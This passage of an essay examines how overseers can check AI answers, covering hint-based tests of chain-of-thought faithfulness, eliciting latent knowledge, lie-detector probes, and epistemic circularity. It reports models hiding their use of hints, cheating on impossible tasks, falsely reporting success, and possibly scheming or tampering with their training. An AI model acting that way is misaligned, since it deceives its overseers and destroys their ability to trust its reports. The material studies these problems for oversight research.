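Finnveden has suggested that an AI could attach a long justification to each answer. If the justification were solid enough, it would matter less why the AI wrote it. Ideally, people could check individually that every step is correct, and the conclusion would follow, though he thinks this may not be feasible.

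A reader can check a complete proof without knowing how or why the AI produced it. Claude's certificate that 474,397,531 is prime would be just as good if Claude had copied it, guessed it, or written it only to win the reader's trust, because the reader does the multiplications herself.

How strongly the twelve accurate citations about the metal's conductivity support the new design, by contrast, depends on how the AI chose them. If it had drawn twelve of the thousand published measurements at random and all twelve favoured the design, the list would be strong evidence that most of the thousand do, because the chance of this would be less than one in 4,000 if only half did. But an AI that went looking for favourable measurements could produce the same list even if the other 988 were unfavourable. The engineer cannot tell which of these happened by reading the twelve papers.

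The same problem applies to the 180 pages. If the chain of thought showed that the AI had run its simulation forty times with slightly different settings and submitted the one run that stayed under the temperature limit, she would be right to reject the result, even if everything in the final argument were accurate.

### Testing stated reasons with a planted hint

A chain of thought is *faithful* if its stated reasons match the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for this. Each step must affect the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning, so the model can't have settled it on other grounds and made up reasons afterwards. The account must include every important cause. Finally, the steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. This last condition seems out of place, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model that reasoned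 badly and described its reasoning exactly would still be faithful.

Researchers can't simply compare a model's stated reasons with its real ones, so they plant a known cause. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers, say, B. Then they ask again and add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They leave out the cases where the model didn't switch.

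Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated it on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The table also includes results by James Chua and Owain Evans, which Barez and colleagues report.

| Test | Model | How often it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
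| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. The scores also depend on the details of the test, as the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 points. And in a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A good score on harmful hints is therefore weak evidence that a model will admit to a shortcut that happened to work.

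Users may see less than the researchers did. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two case by case and found that they diverged 55.4% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best score in the table, the figure was 92.5%. Most final answers are much shorter than the reasoning, so some omissions are expected. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. An engineer who uses one of their models may have to rely on a summary.

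### Two readings of the results

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without other evidence that it is faithful. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought made claims that depend on faithfulness, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. They suspect that chains of thought can be unfaithful because language models do many computations in parallel, and a single sequence of steps can describe only some of them. In one experiment they cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12.

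Other findings also suggest that some of the reasoning a model writes may not contribute to its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of openly available models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false. They took chains of thought that failed the test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

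Zaman and Srivastava also had three small models answer each question many times. One model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint about a professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that many omissions come from compression. But if every attempt has the same chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, then $1-(1-p)^{16} = 0.9$ gives a $p$ of only about 13%. An overseer who reads one chain of thought would usually see no mention of the hint.

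The strongest evidence for the hopeful reading comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR took maths problems that the models failed ten times out of ten and added clues that took some work to decipher. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. If a model then solved the problem, it must have used the clue.

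METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out some reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This is a looser standard than the one in the table, because a model could pass by working through the clue without identifying it as a clue. When METR required an explicit mention, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The models often ignored clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues consistently.

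METR then tested whether another AI could tell from the reasoning alone that a model had used a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks odd when no working leads up to it. So checking the steps as an argument can also help show whether they are the real reasons. But if only one run in 100 used a clue, most of the detector's alarms would be false, with about 376 false alarms and 99 correct ones in 10,000 runs.

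The two readings are easier to reconcile if we consider how hard the task is. The three hints that METR borrowed from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model it tried, so a model could use them without writing anything down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into chains of thought and found that whether they affected what came next depended on the difficulty of the task. An AI could hardly devise a new simulation method without written working, so its chain of thought would probably show the engineer most of the main steps. But it could slightly prefer figures that favour the new design without any written working, so she shouldn't count on finding that preference in the chain of thought.

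### What the AI knows and what a person would conclude

Even a faithful chain of thought may leave out something the AI knows, because the AI didn't need it for the answer. The overseer could ask about it directly, but then she would have to know whether the reply is honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

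The AI has a *predictor*, which predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a planned sequence of actions. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond in place. The predictor could hardly predict that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computations.

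The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Training could produce either a *direct translator*, which expresses the content of the predictor's internal computations in human terms, or a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a person would conclude from the footage and the plan.

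| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| A thief obviously tampers with the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers in a way nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

The training questions come only from the first three rows, where both reporters are always right, so nothing in the training favours the honest one. If people sometimes mislabel examples, it even favours the human simulator. For instance, if the footage fools them in one case in 100, the direct translator loses 1% of its marks and the human simulator loses none.

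Better training examples help only up to a point. Someone could plan a theft that would fool other people and then label the example correctly. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would mislabel this example, but one that imitated an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get it right. The second reporter would fail only when a trick relies on something no human understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's electronics. AI assistants could teach people about some of these effects, but training could then produce a reporter that imitates the better-informed people.

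The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward a reporter if its answers varied with the details of the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator mostly needs the footage. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: a reporter could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without conveying what the predictor knows.

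These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even one coherent case where it fails, because they want methods that would keep working for far more capable systems. They find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

This case separates the two standards for evidence most clearly. The human simulator is designed to give the answers that human checks would support, while the direct translator gives the answers that the AI's knowledge supports, which are likely to be true as long as the AI is usually right. The engineer could expose the misleading citations by looking up the other 988 measurements. But the two reporters would do equally well on any question she could check, so even a million correct answers would be no evidence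 about which one she had. If she asked whether the AI's simulation method describes real coolant, "yes" might mean that it does, or only that an engineer who studied the 180 pages would think so.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Researchers can try to read information from a model's internal state instead of relying on what it writes. To do this, they can train a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of these numbers. Training sets the weights so that the sum is, for example, high for true statements and low for false ones.

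Probes can detect things that a reader of the chain of thought would miss. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint. The probes did as well as an AI that read the whole chain of thought when they were applied before the model had written any reasoning, and better when they were applied after it had finished.

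But a probe trained on statements that people know to be true or false could learn to detect either truth or what people believe or expect to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates truth from expectation by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expects a false statement. Many probes that researchers had presented as lie detectors failed to generalize to this kind of test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play with a character who states falsehoods, and also reports failures.

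*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests matching probes to particular kinds of deception, and finds that its probes respond more to intent than to content. Such probes would help against an AI that sets out to lie, but might not help against a human simulator, which could give a false answer without intending to deceive.

Another approach avoids human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of claims as true or false by searching for the labels $D$ with the highest score

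$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

$P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The model can predict a missing label with confidence if the labels track whether the claims are correct and it has a good sense of correctness, but not if the labels are random. The penalty for contradictions rules out tricks such as labeling every claim true. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had found.

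This method worked as well as training on the correct labels when the task was to judge simple maths solutions or common misconceptions. It also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the correct labels had leaked into the training, so they removed the labels from the files and ran it again. But when they arbitrarily decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The method can only find a concept that the model already has and treats as relevant.

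The score doesn't require that concept to be truth. Labels that record what an educated person would believe could also be consistent and easy to predict. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent to a model than truth, and they tested some simpler ones. In one experiment, a model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This made the methods less accurate. In another, the task was to sort political comments by accuracy, but most methods sorted them by their politics.

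Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which almost every example was correct, and questions with no definite answer. No method they tested was reliable on any of the three challenges, whether it used no labels or only labels for easier questions. Combining methods helped only partly. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Training models to be honest about their reasons has had limited success so far. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to penalise inconsistent explanations, but the models often went back to plausible but false ones on complex problems. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that rewarding correct answers made reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

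*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which reduced sycophancy by telling a model how strict its evaluator was, addresses the problem of the two reporters more directly. It aims to teach the model how its answers should change as the evaluator improves, and then have it answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The model might interpret the ideal evaluator as someone who has all the information the model has, or as the most careful human it can represent. Examples labelled by humans would fit both interpretations.

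## Questions with no test except human judgement

Every method so far depends on questions with known answers. An AI's track record is based on its answers to them, and researchers need them to find out whether debate favours the truth or whether a probe detects it. But people will also want AI's help with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a treaty signed now would make the world safer in fifty years, or whether machines can be conscious. The AI can offer an argument, but people can do little to test it beyond judging whether it convinces them.

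### Hidden facts and matters of judgement

Sometimes a fact exists but nobody can observe it in time. The reactor either would or wouldn't stay below its temperature limit with two pumps off, and the treaty either would or wouldn't help. In other cases, human judgement partly determines what counts as correct. Suppose the AI puts the chance of overheating at one in 100,000 per year, and the engineer asks whether that risk is acceptable. The answer depends partly on what the people who live near the reactor value, so no instrument can measure it.

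For hidden facts, truth-conducive evidence means the same as before. A method of forecasting the effects of treaties either tends to give true answers or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of it. But nobody can measure how often its fifty-year forecasts are true, because the first result takes fifty years to arrive. In the meantime, an overseer can test the method on two-year forecasts, though she also has to judge whether success over two years carries over to fifty.

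For matters of judgement, she first has to decide what would make an answer right. If an acceptable risk is one the neighbours would accept after hearing the facts and thinking them over, their considered opinion partly determines the right answer, as well as being evidence of it. They can still be mistaken. If they agree because an AI misled them about the chance of an accident, they have not accepted the real risk. An AI trained on approval might also gradually change what they value, and the standard for judging its answers would then shift along with the answers.

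Some philosophers think there are moral facts that all of humanity could be wrong about, while others think moral truth depends in some way on human attitudes. An overseer would have to take a side before she could say what a good record on moral questions would look like.

### Fuzzy tasks and undetected errors

AI safety research involves many questions about hidden facts. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that these questions could make it dangerous to hand the research over to AI, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

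Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can state exact rules for whether a picture contains a bus, but people are very good at telling. The paper is about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. One of its examples is the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Most 19th-century physicists believed in it without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

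Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new system, and it helps to assess its successor. Researchers can't put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then face the fuzzy task of judging what the results imply about the real system.

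Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. The paper gives five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to find:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the system under test could learn from the name that it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
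- **Correlated work.** Agents that share training data and internal weights are likely to share errors.
- **Volume.** AI can produce so many studies that nobody can trace how they depend on one another.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** Some solutions may use concepts that people can't follow, much like the method in the engineer's 180 pages.

These are mostly predictions, and the evidence for them is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that models produce misleading work under pressure, but the rates could be measured only because someone could check the work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

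The claim that feedback may come too late seems harder to answer. Most fields survive bad judgement because later work exposes it. Physics eventually abandoned the ether, while psychology corrects itself more slowly because its hypotheses are harder to test. An error in a safety assessment may not be exposed until deployment, and by then the damage could be catastrophic. Developers do get earlier feedback from weaker systems, whose misbehaviour is often obvious. They still have to judge whether a method that worked on those systems will work on one more capable than any human.

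### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten studies test whether a new AI system is safe, and all ten are favourable. Each study gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the system is safe and 45% of the time if it is unsafe, so each result favours "safe" by 2 to 1. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. An overseer who started at even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1%.

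Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell a test from real use, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe system behaves well in every test, and each study gives a favourable result 90% of the time either way. The studies are otherwise independent. The combined ratio is then

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.45^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}} = \frac{1}{0.9/1024 + 0.1} \approx 9.9.$$

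The chance that the system is unsafe is now about 9%, over 90 times the earlier figure. Further studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Favourable studies | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10.0 |

The ratio can never pass 10 to 1, because there is a 10% chance that the studies can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Correcting each study separately doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer might work out that a single study is worth only 1.8 to 1, but if she then multiplied the ten ratios, she would get about 395 to 1. Testing the assumption that the studies can tell the difference would be much more useful. If that cut the chance that they can't to 1%, the same ten studies would favour "safe" by about 91 to 1.

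The overseer in this example knows what the studies have in common, but in practice she may not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do, without anyone noticing how much depends on it. Reviewers can easily spot that two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

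An AI could pick out the few studies that matter most, which would make the connections easier to trace, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions helps if they are easier to judge than the whole, but experts could still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant a certain experiment is to whether the new system is scheming. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to do this when the answers are probabilities that depend on each other.

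### Scoring an AI against expert opinion

When there is no answer key, researchers can use expert opinion as one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* to test whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

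Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%. But among judgements that researchers said they were strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs so that none would dominate the test. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree with the labels 77% of the time.

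The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. That is weak evidence of good judgement, because if all 19 models had guessed, the best would have scored at least that well about half the time. There are some signs that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues report that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those pairs, the models tended to prefer the proposal that better answered its question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten points either way, so the test is a poor guide to which model is better.

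A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The models used little reasoning and could not search the web, so the commenter doubted that either side had given a considered opinion.

Even with more time, agreement with experts could show that a model can stand in for them, but not that it judges better than they do. If the experts' labels are right 80% of the time, a model that always chose the better proposal would score 80%, while one that reproduced all the experts' mistakes would score 100%. In TheoPhysEval, the physicists whose answers differed from GPT-6 Astra's could find the errors by going back to their calculations. The researchers who judged these proposals had no such check and could only reconsider their judgements.

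Agreement among the experts is also ambiguous. Two people who are independently right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of questions with two possible answers ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). But two people with no insight could agree just as often if they had been taught the same fashionable ideas.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Experiments might eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but they couldn't settle how much novelty should count, so disagreements over such weightings may have no single right label for a model to match.

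Two other tests avoid expert labels. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgement by the results of experiments. At least two experts attempted each task after spending 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They had the same limits on time and computing as the AI systems, and the same AI model wrote the code for both. The best human attempt at each task serves as the expert baseline. Because the scores come from experiments, a model could show better judgement than the experts, which would be impossible if it were scored on matching their labels.

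In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the communities. This test has an objective answer key, but what a field publishes next is not always what it should have worked on. For example, a similar test in 1880 would have rewarded proposals to study the ether, a concept physicists later abandoned.

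### How people find truths they can't check

People have answered many questions that nobody knew how to answer beforehand. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests asking how they did it and whether AI training could work the same way. He describes four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | In human inquiry | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | An idea solves a practical problem or predicts an experiment | Reward the model for results |
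| Peer review | Colleagues judge each other's work | Reward the model for a judge's approval, as in debate |
| Good-faith work | People who care about a problem spend years on it and share what they find | Let the model think for a long time, then train it on what it worked out |
| Markets | Investors back an idea before anyone knows whether it will succeed | Train the model to forecast, then reward ideas that would change its forecasts |

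Outcomes are important, but they reward people for making discoveries, not for sharing them, and a company may prefer to keep its discoveries secret. Hubinger is sceptical of peer review. Researchers can optimise their work to get past human reviewers. In several sciences, they adjusted their analyses until they had something publishable, and many of the results later failed to replicate. Hubinger thinks most good science comes from people who sincerely want to solve a problem. He also considers markets a promising and neglected model for AI training.

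One critic replies that philosophy lacks most of these mechanisms. Philosophers rarely have outcomes to observe, and a market in answers about free will would never pay out. Peer review exists, but Hubinger trusts it least. That leaves good-faith work, which requires an AI that already aims at the truth and is good at philosophy. An overseer who could establish that an AI had both qualities would have solved most of her problem. The same critic worries about a future AI that is not good at philosophy but seems so to most people, including the leaders of companies and governments.

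Another reply is that testing a few claims might be enough to keep the rest reliable. If AI agents reward each other's arguments and nothing outside the group tests them, they could settle on almost any shared convention, true or false. Experiments on even a small share of their claims would count against conventions that led to wrong answers on those claims. The researcher who suggested this had not tried it yet. It seems more likely to work for long-range strategy, which involves many shorter-range predictions, than for moral philosophy, where it is unclear which observations would count as evidence.

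### Trying oversight methods on questions with answers

Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that can't be tested directly. He calls research *conceptual* when neither experiments nor formal methods can yet show whether it is right, and he agrees that people have a poor record of settling such questions by argument. But he thinks the work needed to automate conceptual research may be mostly empirical. Researchers can plant an error in a philosophical argument and see whether debate, or another oversight method, leads people to it. They can also build a simulation of a small civilisation, ask an AI to forecast its future, and then run the simulation to check the forecast.

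Bowkis and colleagues propose tests of the same kind, despite their pessimism. Researchers could give an AI research problems that people solved after its training data ends. They could also have non-experts oversee work that experts can judge, using the experts' verdicts as ground truth. One team could tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team could try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also have an AI forecast events that affect one another, to test whether it combines correlated evidence correctly or multiplies ratios as if the evidence were independent.

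Tests like these are better at ruling methods out than at approving them. A method that misses planted errors in philosophy will probably miss unplanted ones too. Passing is weaker evidence, because people plant errors they can think of, and an AI's own errors may be unfamiliar. Using experts as the ground truth also limits the test to questions that some human can judge. Carlsmith doubts that ordinary online workers could ever evaluate new string theory research, however much help they had, and people may one day be in that position with AI research.

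The tests also share the assumption that a method which works on questions with answers will work on questions without them. The arithmetic of the ten studies applies here too. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and an unreliable method would then pass as easily as a reliable one, no number of passed tests can raise the odds that the method is reliable by more than a factor of 10. Researchers could make the assumption safer by choosing test questions that people could only argue about at the time and that later evidence settled, as happened with the ether. The test would be fair only if that evidence were too recent to be in the AI's training data.

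## Why each standard depends on the other

An overseer can use truth-conducive evidence only if she has a reason she can assess for thinking it is truth-conducive. Her own checks need support too, because a passed check is weak evidence unless she usually catches errors. Each standard therefore relies on the other, so the reasoning may be circular.

Suppose a laboratory has ten identical-looking thermometers, and only one is accurate. The accurate one's readings are excellent evidence of the temperature, but a technician can't use them if she doesn't know which thermometer it is. She could put all ten in melting ice and discard those that don't read 0 °C. The engineer has the same problem if ten AIs disagree about the cooling system and one of them is almost always right. If an eleventh AI tells her which one to believe, she needs a reason to trust the eleventh.

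People more easily overlook that checking needs support, because following an argument doesn't feel like reading an instrument. Someone who works through a short proof seems simply to see that the conclusion follows, but people have felt just as sure of mistaken arguments. Bergmann notes in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that philosophers have often had very strong intuitions in favour of falsehoods. A check can also fail for reasons outside the argument. In one case, reviewers objected to a formula that OpenAI hadn't written, because software had dropped an overbar.

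The value of a passed check depends on how often sound and unsound arguments pass. If a reviewer approves 99% of sound arguments and 98% of unsound ones, her approval is almost no evidence that an argument is sound, however carefully she reads. Finding those rates requires testing her on arguments already known to be sound or unsound, so a human checker needs a track record too.

### Circular support for basic sources

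Somebody also had to establish which of the test arguments were sound, presumably by checking them. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines this kind of circle using sight. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can look, or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Someone would have to read any further instrument too, so any record of how often the senses are right relies on the senses. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use the source itself. He thinks memory and reasoning are probably basic too.

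The track-record argument for the senses is *epistemically circular*, meaning that anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on the senses in practice. It isn't logically circular, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and an argument is logically circular only if its conclusion is one of its premises.

Alston argues that such a record can still justify the conclusion. If seeing the goldfinch is enough to justify believing in it when there is no reason for doubt, nobody first has to prove that sight is reliable. But the record can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person would reject the premises. Nor can anyone justify every premise a belief rests on, because the chain of premises soon returns to the original claim.

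A crystal ball could have a record of the same kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later passage in which Alston admits that his answer offers people "a stone instead of bread". They wanted to know which sources to trust, and he has told them only that a reliable source can support its own reliability.

### An AI that grades its own answers

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, grades its answers by working through each problem again, and reports a score of 100%. If it makes the same mistakes both times, it will report 100% whether its true error rate is zero or 20%, so the score is not evidence for either rate.

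Jonathan Vogel described a similar case in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, though it does. Each time she looks at it, she believes the tank contains what the gauge shows, and concludes that the gauge was right that time. After many readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Every step seems justified under process reliabilism, because her eyesight, the gauge and inductive reasoning are all reliable, yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and took it as an argument against reliabilism.

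In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She can know beforehand that it will support the gauge if the gauge works and produce no evidence against the gauge if it doesn't. In another of his examples, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true. An overseer can check an AI developer's evaluation for the same flaw by asking what score a bad system would have got.

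Like other consistency checks, self-grading can reveal random errors. An AI that judged the same yes-or-no questions twice and got a random 20% wrong each time would contradict itself on about 32% of them, so a perfect score would rule out random errors at that rate.

Philosophers have found it hard to say where bootstrapping goes wrong. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. A card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his colour vision worked. Vogel proposed that a method cannot establish its own reliability. Cohen objects that this rule either still lets the method establish its own perfect record, which is nearly as absurd, or stops him from concluding even that the first card is red.

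Cohen thinks no step is faulty. Before seeing any card, someone testing his colour vision can already reason that if it looks red, it is red. The test adds nothing to whatever reason he already had to trust his colour vision. Similarly, anyone entitled to accept the AI's grades was already entitled to accept its answers, so the perfect score gives them no further reason to trust it.

### The externalist reply

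In 2002 Cohen showed that the problem affects reliabilism and every other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. On these theories, people can use what they learned from the source to conclude that the source is reliable, which makes knowledge of its reliability too easy to get. Cohen called this the problem of *easy knowledge*. If people instead had to know first that the source is reliable, they would have to learn this from another source, whose reliability they would also have to know first, and they would eventually run out of sources. So knowledge of reliability seems to be either too easy to get or impossible.

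Bergmann replies by accepting some circularity. He argues that people can know something only if some beliefs are justified without a prior argument that their source is reliable, and any theory that allows such beliefs also allows circular support. He thinks this support can help someone who merely considers the possibility that a source is unreliable, but is useless to someone who seriously doubts the source, because the doubt extends to the premises. He also admits that a crystal-ball gazer with consistent beliefs could make a parallel argument for every one the externalist makes. The externalist can say that sight is reliable and crystal balls aren't, but may have no argument that would convince the gazer.

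This reply is reasonable for the engineer's own eyesight and arithmetic, which she doesn't seriously doubt. It doesn't help her with a new AI, which she is evaluating because she doesn't yet know whether to trust it. She may also have to convince other people. Lynch (2009) argues in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement* that externalism may answer the sceptic but gives people with rival basic principles no rational way to settle an open conflict.

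The engineer needs evidence about the AI's answers that doesn't come from the AI, just as Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum notes that philosophers have said very little about what makes a dipstick independent. As with a second expert's agreement, the evidence's value depends on whether its source could have detected the AI's error, so a test with one pump switched off would probably be better than another copy of the AI. Where no such source exists and only an AI can test an AI's answers, the AI becomes something like a basic source. People would then have to trust it as they trust their eyes, but without a lifetime of using it.

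### Tools that move the boundary

Independent checks often depend on tools, and whether evidence counts as checkable depends on the time and tools at hand. A computer can instantly confirm the certificate that 474,397,531 is prime. By hand, calculating just one of the powers in the certificate takes about 42 multiplications of numbers with up to nine digits, most of them followed by a long division. Training also makes more evidence checkable, and losing skill makes less of it checkable. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) worries about "expertise atrophy", in which professionals who always defer to an AI lose the skill to check it.

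This seems to undermine the distinction. If an AI that reviews simulations counts as a tool, the engineer could "check" her 180 pages by asking it whether they are right. She would be trusting the AI without following its reasoning, but she doesn't follow what happens inside her calculator either. The two tools differ in degree. People have tested calculators far more thoroughly, calculators do a much narrower job, and anyone can repeat a sum on another calculator.

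Checkability and truth-conduciveness both come in degrees, but they are different properties. If a reader took a course in fluid dynamics, the 180 pages would become easier for them to check, but the AI's method would be no better at predicting how real coolant behaves. Improving the AI's method could make its results more accurate but even harder to check.

### When a reviewer objects to a reliable AI

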